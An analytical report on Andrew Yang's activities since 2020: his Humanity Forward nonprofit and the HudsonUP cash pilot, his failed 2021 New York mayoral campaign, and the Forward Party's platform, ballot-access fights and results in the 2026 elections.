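On March 5, 2020, Yang launched a nonprofit, Humanity Forward, to keep promoting the campaign's ideas. Reports that day differed on whether it would take part in elections. CNN (2020), which had hired Yang as a commentator, quoted a pledge on the group's website to "endorse and provide resources to political candidates" who embraced basic income, and The Washington Times (2020) reported the same intention. According to The Verge's *Andrew Yang is starting a non-profit to ‘rewrite’ the economy*, the group would neither endorse candidates nor donate to them. The website is better evidence than The Verge's report of what the group intended at its launch.

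Yang also planned to give $500,000 to one New York town through monthly cheques of $1,000 to each resident, according to The Week's *Andrew Yang is launching a nonprofit to make universal basic income*. That sum would have paid about 42 people for a year, too few to cover a town.

The pandemic changed the plan within weeks. Humanity Forward promised $1,000 each to 1,000 working poor households in the Bronx, all clients of the financial counselling charity Neighborhood Trust, which announced the gift in *Humanity Forward Coronavirus Relief Fund To Gift UBI* (2020). The money had reached families by late April. One recipient said in News 12's *Nonprofits team up to give $1,000 to Bronx families* (2020) that it was helping him buy groceries. The Hill's *Jack Dorsey giving $5 million to Andrew Yang for COVID-19 relief ‘micro-grants’* reported that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, gave $5 million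 for grants of $250 to nearly 20,000 more people. These were single gifts to people in need, so the Bronx announcement used the term "universal basic income" very loosely.

Humanity Forward also lobbied Congress for cash payments to the public. Congress approved three rounds, worth up to $3,200 per person. Yang did not claim credit for them, but he told BloombergQuint that they amounted to "a very, very large trial" of basic income.

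### The Hudson pilot

The closest thing to the promised town experiment was HudsonUP, in Hudson, New York, a city of about 6,000 people. PBS NewsHour named Yang's organisation as one of the pilot's funders. From autumn 2020 it paid 25 residents $500 a month for five years. The pilot added 50 people in 2021 and 53 in 2022, so the last payments run into 2027. Organisers chose the recipients by a weighted lottery among adults with incomes at or below the area's median.

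Employment among recipients rose from 29% to 63% after one year, according to the Jain Family Institute's *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot releases year one report*. But the payments began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work and would soon find jobs anyway. Only 15 of the first 25 recipients agreed to take part in the research.

*HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot* (Hamilton, deCamara and Ford, 2026) covers all five years and is more sober. Recipients said the money helped them through layoffs, a birth and car payments. One compared it to landing on a cotton bed instead of a bed of nails. Yet most respondents still could not cover a $400 emergency at the end, and many of those who moved did so because of rising rents or bad housing. Employment in the first group peaked at 85.7% in the summer of 2023 and later settled in the mid-60s. In the third group it fell from 85.7% to the mid-50s.

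These percentages come from very few people. Seven people from the first group answered the survey in the summer of 2023, so 85.7% means six of them. In the last survey, 22 of the 128 recipients responded. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, but they still conclude that recipients did not significantly cut back on work and that this debunks fears about cash discouraging it. Their design cannot support those conclusions. The much larger OpenResearch trial, which had a comparison group, found a small fall in work. The Hudson study is more useful for describing how people used the money than for testing what the money caused.

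### What Humanity Forward does now

Humanity Forward now describes its work as educating lawmakers on bipartisan policy. The news items on its website cover the child tax credit, paid family leave and a 2022 law on counting electoral votes, and the latest is from February 2024. The group was still making grants in 2025, when it gave $50,000 to a paid leave campaign, according to Kindora, a company that compiles data on charitable funders.

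Its sister foundation still pays some people directly. In 2024 it distributed about $690,000 to 97 patients in a University of Pennsylvania trial of guaranteed income, according to the tax filing reproduced by Siviq. It also gave $1 million to American Policy Ventures, a group that works to reduce polarisation and, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *American Policy Ventures*, encourages cooperation across party lines. Donations to the foundation fell from $12 million in 2020 to $1.4 million in 2024. The filing does not list Yang as a director or officer.

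### The race for mayor

Yang announced his run for mayor in January 2021. Tusk Strategies, a consulting and lobbying firm, had recruited him. Its founder, Bradley Tusk, had managed Michael Bloomberg's 2009 re-election campaign and had clients including Uber and AT&T. New York magazine reported that Tusk was looking for a candidate friendly to his business interests and turned to Yang after his first choice fell through. Yang told BloombergQuint only that his team and Tusk's had talked and then evaluated the idea.

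The firm supplied both campaign managers, the policy director and the press secretary. None of Yang's main rivals had recruited their campaign managers this way. The Intercept's *What Happened to Andrew Yang?* reported that the firm itself paid at least seven senior staff, while the campaign's finance reports showed only bulk payments of about $300,000 to the firm. The city's campaign finance regulator said that the campaign had so far met its requirements.

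This arrangement encouraged the view that Yang was a front for his consultants, but staff told The Intercept that he was harder to manage than that. When a police captains' union endorsed him, some aides advised him to at least keep quiet about it, but he publicised it.

At first Yang looked like the favourite in the mayoral race. In late March his campaign's polls showed him with 25% of first choices and a double-digit lead over Eric Adams, the Brooklyn borough president and a former police officer. Outside polls showed a smaller lead. Goodkind (2021), in *Andrew Yang has a tough fight ahead of him*, noted that half of likely Democratic voters had not yet picked a first choice. Because 85% of New Yorkers already knew of Yang, he had less to gain from further publicity than his rivals did.

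### Cash relief

Many voters liked Yang for a basic income that he was not offering in his mayoral campaign. When BloombergQuint asked people on the street why they supported him, several mentioned the policy. A Freedom Dividend for New Yorkers would have cost more than the city's whole budget, which the city must balance by law.

Yang proposed "cash relief" for the poorest New Yorkers instead. The city would spend $1 billion a year on about 500,000 people, an average of $2,000 each, or $167 a month. The average payment would be a sixth of the Freedom Dividend, and less than 6% of the city's population would receive one. Payments would vary, with the aim of lifting every resident to at least half of the city's poverty threshold.

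The two plans also had different rules on existing benefits and citizenship. Many people on benefits would have had to give some up to receive the Freedom Dividend, but cash relief would have come on top of state and federal aid. Sasha Ahuja, one of the campaign's managers, and a colleague drew up the cash relief plan and consulted the director of the Stockton trial about how it should treat existing benefits. Undocumented residents would have qualified for cash relief, while the Freedom Dividend was for citizens only. Yang told BloombergQuint that the change mattered little to him because he had always objected to bureaucracy more than to the safety net.

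Targeting brought back some of the bureaucracy that a universal payment avoids. The city would have to find the recipients and decide how much each should get, and Ahuja could give few details of how it would do this, beyond working with the agencies that ran existing programmes. Many recipients had no bank account, so Yang wanted to set up a public "People's Bank" first, which could have delayed payments for up to two years. He looked to higher taxes on vacant commercial property, savings elsewhere in the budget and private donors, whom he would not name, to fund the payments.

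Robert Hartley, the Columbia economist who had found that the Freedom Dividend would deepen poverty for some children, viewed this plan more favorably. He said it would double some recipients' disposable income. Yang conceded that $1 billion was not enough.

Cash relief had another weakness as a way to win votes. Adams proposed expanding a tax credit for low-paid workers, which he said would give 900,000 New Yorkers $3,000 a year. Yang's plan could reach people without jobs, which a work credit does not, but a voter comparing the headline figures would have found Adams's plan more generous.

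### Inexperience, absence and homelessness

Yang had never held office, and the campaign exposed gaps in his knowledge. At a forum on homelessness in May, he suggested creating shelters for victims of domestic violence, and the moderator pointed out that the city already had them. He seemed not to recognise a recently repealed law that had kept police disciplinary records secret. Later that month, he announced at a press conference that he would take control of the subway from the state, but he could not explain how. He said he would make his case to the state government and the public, and his policy adviser added that it made little sense to ask a candidate exactly how the financing would work.

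Critics also faulted Yang for spending part of the pandemic at his family's second home outside the city. He asked people to imagine working in a two-bedroom apartment with two children at school online. BloombergQuint pointed out that millions of New Yorkers were living in such conditions.

The sharpest criticism followed the last debate, on June 16. Yang defended a plan to place more mentally ill homeless people in institutions, saying, "Mentally ill homeless men are changing the character of our neighborhoods." When others objected, he answered that residents had a right to walk the streets without fearing attack. Critics called the remarks harmful and misinformed. Chris Coffey, his other campaign manager, told The Intercept that he heard little about them after the first few hours and would not have ranked them among the race's top ten issues. The debate took place six days before the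 primary, after Yang had been slipping in the polls for weeks, so it cannot have caused most of his decline.

### The ranked-choice count

In the Board of Elections' final count, Yang had about 115,000 first-choice votes, or 12%. As officials eliminated the candidates below him, he gained about 20,000 ballots from their supporters. By the sixth round he had just over 135,000, or 15% of the remaining ballots, compared with 35% for Adams. Kathryn Garcia, a former sanitation commissioner, and Maya Wiley, a civil rights lawyer, were also ahead of him, so officials eliminated Yang next.

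Before the vote, BloombergQuint suggested that Yang could still win if enough people ranked him second. But the three candidates with the most supporters, Adams, Garcia and Wiley, all stayed in the count after Yang was eliminated, so their ballots could not move to him even if many of their voters had ranked him second.

Yang's first-count support fell by four-fifths under Iowa's rule and grew by about a sixth under New York's. He lost both contests because too few people made him their first choice.

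### Why he lost in New York

Coffey told The Intercept that the result would probably have been different if the city had reopened more slowly and crime had not become the dominant issue. Yang had offered cheerfulness and recovery to a city in lockdown, but by June people were going out again. Adams was the obvious choice for voters concerned about safety.

Other staff thought the campaign had made this worse. It had begun with hope and an anti-poverty plan, but then some of its leaders, including Yang, decided that voters wanted law and order. That put him in direct competition with a former police officer who could also speak about having been beaten by police as a teenager. They also thought Yang lacked depth on city issues, most of which were new to him. One staff member thought this made him more easily swayed by the donors he was spending much of his time with.

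Yang did not respond to The Intercept's questions. According to his staff, he thought the press had become unfair to him, and he trusted internal polls that showed him within reach of winning until a few days before the vote.

Crime helps explain why Adams won, but not why Yang also finished behind Garcia and Wiley. Garcia appealed to voters because she knew how to run the city's departments, and Wiley ran to the left of Adams. The Intercept found that some of the working-class neighbourhoods where Adams did best had also voted for left-wing candidates, which suggests that voters there did not simply want tougher policing. Voters who cared most about safety, competence or progressive policy could each choose a candidate with stronger credentials on that issue than Yang.

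Yang's inexperience therefore explains more of the result than crime does, although his decline coincided with both the reopening and the closer scrutiny, and the vote totals cannot separate their effects. The result does weaken the old complaint that too little media coverage held him back. In New York he had the coverage his supporters had wanted for him in 2019, but his share of first-choice votes was about half of what his own polls had shown in March.

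That summer he announced a new book, *Forward: Notes on the Future of Our Democracy*. He had talked about it openly during the campaign and posted a chapter online, until his staff persuaded him that he could appear to be running for mayor to sell it.

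## The Forward Party and Yang's work since 2021

In *Forward*, published in October 2021, Yang shifted his focus from policy proposals to why the government does so little. Politicians, he wrote, get ahead by "accruing resources and retaining office," whether or not they solve anything. He put much of the blame on party primaries. Most congressional districts lean so far towards one party that its nominee is almost certain to win in November, and few people vote in that party's primary. If 20,000 of a district's 100,000 voters take part in the dominant party's primary, a candidate who gets 10,001 of their votes has effectively won the seat. Once in office, that politician has more to fear from those 20,000 voters than from everyone else, and compromising with the other party may draw a primary challenger.

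Yang had been a Democrat since 1995. On October 4, 2021, he announced that he had registered as an independent, according to Ballotpedia's *Andrew Yang leaves Democratic Party* (2021). *Andrew Yang Says Goodbye to the Democratic Party* (Griffiths, 2021) quotes the blog post in which he praised individual public servants but wrote that "our system is stuck," partly because of worsening polarisation. He thought he could be more honest about it from outside the party.

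The Outside the Beltway blog post *Andrew Yang Quits Democratic Party* replied that this explanation made no sense. It was awkward because New York lets only registered party members vote in its primaries, so Yang had given up his vote in the contests he considered decisive. Forward later advised its supporters to stay registered as Democrats or Republicans so they could vote in primaries.

Yang's first remedy was the open primary, in which people may vote without registering with the party, so candidates have to consider independents as well as partisans. Yang favoured a version that the businesswoman Katherine Gehl calls Final Five Voting. All the candidates run in a single primary, and voters rank the top five in the general election. Ranked-choice voting, under which Yang had just lost in New York, gives candidates a reason to court their rivals' supporters, whose second choices may decide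 the result. Neither rule guarantees moderation, since independents still have to turn up for an open primary, and those who do may not be moderates.

States set most of these rules, and many of the states where citizens can put a law directly on the ballot vote Republican. Yang expected reform to look partisan there if it came from a group of Democrats. This is partly why he started a new party instead of a caucus within the Democratic Party.

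### From committee to party

Forward began on October 5, 2021, as a political action committee, an organisation that raises and spends money on elections but has no ballot line. Yang planned to endorse Democrats and Republicans who supported its reforms and to seek federal recognition as a party later. Forward's first platform reflected Yang's own ideas, including universal basic income, 18-year term limits for Congress and a Department of Technology.

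That platform lasted less than ten months. On July 27, 2022, Forward merged with the Renew America Movement, started by former Republican officials, and the Serve America Movement, led by David Jolly, a former Republican congressman from Florida. Election Central's *Moving the United States "Forward"* (2022) names Yang and Christine Todd Whitman, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, as the new party's co-chairs. In a Washington Post article quoted in Northeastern Global News' *Forward Party sends ‘strong warning’ to Democrats and Republicans*, the founders appealed to a "moderate, common-sense majority" and called for ranked-choice voting, open primaries and an end to gerrymandering.

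The merged party adopted no fixed platform beyond such reforms and no longer campaigned for universal basic income, the policy that made Yang famous. Joel Searby, then its managing director, said it would leave positions on guns and abortion to its candidates and local chapters. Candidates who want its endorsement sign a pledge to respect election rules and work collaboratively. They may run as Democrats, Republicans, independents or Forward nominees.

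Yang no longer runs the Forward Party. The party called him co-chair when it put Lindsey Williams Drath in charge of daily operations as chief executive (Forward Party, 2023). GBH's *Forward Party launches bid to disrupt Massachusetts political status quo* (2024) also called him co-chair. His current profile on the party's website, *Andrew Yang*, gives his title as "Founder." Elsewhere the party lists him as one of three founding co-chairs, with Whitman and the cable television executive Michael Willner. Williams Drath is still chief executive, and the party lists Kerry Healey, a former Republican lieutenant governor of Massachusetts, as executive chair.

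### Would it split the vote?

Some Democrats objected that a centrist party would take votes from them and help Republicans win. Most American elections use plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Suppose candidate A gets 45%, B gets 40% and C gets 15%. A wins, but B would have won if C had not run and C's supporters had overwhelmingly backed B.

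Under ranked-choice voting, C's ballots would move to their next choices. If 11 of C's 15 points go to B and 4 go to A, B wins by 51% to 49%. If 9 go to B and 6 go to A, A still wins with 51%. Assuming every ballot has a next choice, B needs more than two-thirds of C's supporters to win, so the transfer changes the winner only if C was a spoiler.

Yang replied that Forward would not split the vote because it would endorse major-party candidates who shared its aims. That holds when the party backs a Democrat or a Republican, but not when it runs its own nominees, most of whom have faced candidates from both major parties in plurality elections.

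Seth Bodnar, an independent endorsed by Forward, finished second in Montana's 2026 Senate race, ahead of the Democrat, Alani Bankhead. An early count gave the Republican, Kurt Alme, 48.5%, Bodnar 37.7% and Bankhead 12.0% (Shinners 2026, *6 Independents Lost and a 7th Trails in Alaska*). Bodnar would have needed about nine in ten of the votes that went to other candidates to overtake Alme, so the divided opposition probably didn't cause his defeat, although it made the loss look worse.

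### A party without a platform

The founders pointed to polls, including a Gallup finding from January 2021 that 62% of Americans thought the country needed a third party. A commentary in the Minnesota Star Tribune noted that they admitted earlier third parties had usually failed and blamed narrow ideology or public indifference. But some of the 62% want a party to the left of the Democrats, and others want one to the right of the Republicans. Forward can appeal to all of them only while it says little about taxes or abortion, and then voters who see its name on a ballot learn little about what its candidate would do. Natalie Shure asked in The New Republic why anyone would build a third party if creating it was the only goal.

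Searby answered that Americans want a party that lets officials meet local needs, without a rigid national list of what to believe. This reply is reasonable for a town council, where a member's views on abortion seldom matter, but much weaker for Congress or a state legislature, whose members vote on the questions the party leaves open. Forward has still kept to the policy. In *Meet the Forward Candidates 2026!* (2026), an invitation to an online event, the party told supporters that it had no "prescriptive policy platform" and relied on its candidates to demonstrate its values.

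Other critics accept the need for reform but doubt that Forward has picked the right reforms. New America's *A third party could be successful. But probably not this one* (2022) cites the political scientist Lee Drutman as an advocate of changes that would help new parties more. One is fusion, which lets several parties nominate the same candidate, so that a small party's supporters can vote under its name without splitting the vote. Another is proportional representation. Ranked-choice voting makes it safer to vote for a small party, but the party still has to finish first to win anything, so Candidate C loses with 15%, as under plurality voting. If Colorado instead elected its eight House members together, in proportion to each party's vote, 15% would win about one seat.

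### Getting on the ballot

In June 2023 Whitman said the party aimed to have ballot access in all 50 states by 2025. By 2026 it had access in six: Colorado, Florida, Minnesota, New Mexico, South Carolina and Utah. Minor parties in South Carolina and Minnesota merged with it, and a merger in Utah enlarged its existing state party.

State rules explain some of the shortfall, and New Mexico's are unusually strict. Ballot Access News' *U.S. District Court Refuses Injunctive Relief to New Mexico Forward Party* calls New Mexico the only state that requires a new party to petition twice, first for the party and then for each nominee. Forward qualified as a minor party there in May 2026. Each of its statewide nominees then needed 14,246 valid signatures, or 2% of the last vote for governor. Democrats needed roughly 2,500 and Republicans roughly 2,350, according to KANW's *New Mexico Forward Party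 sues Secretary of State over disqualifying candidates* (2026).

Signatures only get a Democrat or Republican into a primary, which they still have to win, so the gap is somewhat less unfair than it looks. But a sixfold difference is still hard to justify on that basis, particularly when the new party has already shown support through its first petition.

The New Mexico Forward Party sued the secretary of state, Maggie Toulouse Oliver, and asked for an order putting its candidates on the November ballot. Bob Perls, a former legislator who chaired the state party, was trying to run for the US Senate. *New Mexico Forward Party makes its case for ballot access* (Bowling, 2026) covered the hearing on August 28. Five days later, Judge Margaret Strickland refused the order. KANW (2026) reported that she noted several of the party's candidates had made the ballot since the suit began, which probably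 made parts of the case moot.

Forward appealed, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed a brief supporting the party. On September 17 the Forward Party announced that the appeal had also failed, keeping Perls and another candidate, Michael Vigil, off the ballot. These rulings dealt with emergency relief for one election and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Perls also plans to ask the legislature to lower the requirement in 2027.

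### Members and a Utah senator

Forward had 6,068 registered voters in July 2026, about half of them in Utah. In an election-day statement, *Forward Party CEO Looks Back on Progress for Independent Movement* (Williams Drath, 2026), its chief executive claimed more than 254,000 supporters and 25,500 volunteers. Registration understates the party's following, because many states don't record Forward as an option and the party has encouraged people to keep their existing registrations. But the supporter count is the party's own, and supporters don't commit to voting for its nominees.

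The Forward Party's one state legislator is Emily Buss, a Utah state senator. She replaced Daniel Thatcher, who was elected as a Republican, switched to Forward in March 2025 and retired that December. The party used approval voting, in which people may support as many candidates as they like, to choose his replacement. Buss won that party vote, so she did not face a general electorate until 2026.

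Buss had an advantage that few Forward nominees get, because the Democrat, MacKenzie Miller, left the race and backed her (KSL, *Democrat exits Utah state Senate race, backs Forward Party candidate*). Buss then faced only the Republican, Brooks Benson, in a district whose history favoured his party (Schott, 2026, *Democrat drops out of SD11 race*). On November 7 she trailed by 512 votes, with 49.19% to his 50.81% (KSL, *Utah's only third-party lawmaker trails in bid for full term*). Some provisional and overseas ballots remained, but Benson was already taking part in the Republican senators' leadership elections. The state certified the results on November 23 (KSL, *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*).

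Other Utah races also suggest that Forward candidates do much better against a single opponent. Two more of the party's legislative nominees faced one opponent and took 39% and 31% of the vote. Of the 13 who faced two or more, 12 got less than 15%. Two candidates with no party won seats in the Utah House without a Forward ballot line. KSL called these the first general election victories by independents in the state's modern history.

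### Counting the 2026 wins

The Forward Party's December fundraising appeal, *Celebrate 2026. Build What's Next* (2026), called 2026 a breakthrough. It reported 181 endorsed candidates and 37 wins, "from city councils to statehouses to the U.S. House," with two runoffs due later that month. It did not name the winners or break down the wins by ballot line.

Williams Drath counted 176 endorsed candidates on election day, only 31 of whom were official Forward candidates. The rest included Democrats, Republicans, independents and people running for nonpartisan offices. Results for 22 of the 31 show no first-place finishes. Buss came closest, while Bob Chew, running for the US Senate in Colorado, got 2.6%, and Jay Reeves, running for Minnesota state auditor, got 2.8%. Earlier in the year, two Forward nominees had won village offices in New Paltz, New York, both unopposed. Even if the other nine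 November nominees all won, most of the 37 victories must belong to endorsed candidates who ran under another label or none. Forward did win a contested local race under its own name in 2025, when Jay Doyle became mayor of Georgetown, South Carolina, with 56% of the vote.

Many of the 37 winning candidates might have won without Forward, so the count has the same problem as Venture for America's job totals. Forward endorsed Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, a sitting Republican, only eight days before the election. It also endorsed Jolly, its own co-founder, who had become a Democrat to run for governor of Florida.

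The appeal also claimed that independents in Montana, South Dakota, Idaho and Nebraska "outperformed major-party challengers" to finish second statewide. Only Montana fits that description. *When Democrats Stepped Aside, Independents Outran Them. But Only Slightly* (Shinners, 2026) explains that the Democrats in the other three Senate races had withdrawn. Shinners was chief of staff on Yang's presidential campaign and later Forward's chief strategist, so he had no obvious motive to understate the independents' results.

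He checked whether they had done better than a Democrat would have. His first test took each state's 2024 presidential result and shifted it 15 points toward the Democrats, to match the national swing. By that measure, Dan Osborn in Nebraska and Todd Achilles in Idaho did slightly worse than expected, by 1.2 and 1.5 points. His second test compared them with the Democrats running for governor in the same states on the same day. Osborn lost by 6.8 points and the Democrat by 8.6, while Achilles lost by 23.0 and the Democrat by 24.7. An advantage of under two points is too small to credit confidently to the independent label, because the candidates and their opponents also differed.

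### Endorsements, a phone company and a memoir

Forward ran no presidential candidate in 2024, and Yang supported candidates from his former party, the Democrats. He first backed Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who challenged President Biden in the primaries, and later Kamala Harris, who became the nominee after Biden withdrew. After Harris lost, Yang wrote in Politico that the Democratic Party ought to act more democratically but would not, and that "institutions incapable of reform get replaced."

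In 2025 Yang went back into business with Noble Mobile, a wireless company that gives customers some of their money back if they use little data. In February 2026 he published a memoir, *Hey Yang, Where's My Thousand Bucks?*, and an essay predicting the loss of millions of office jobs. In the memoir he says he will probably run for office again.
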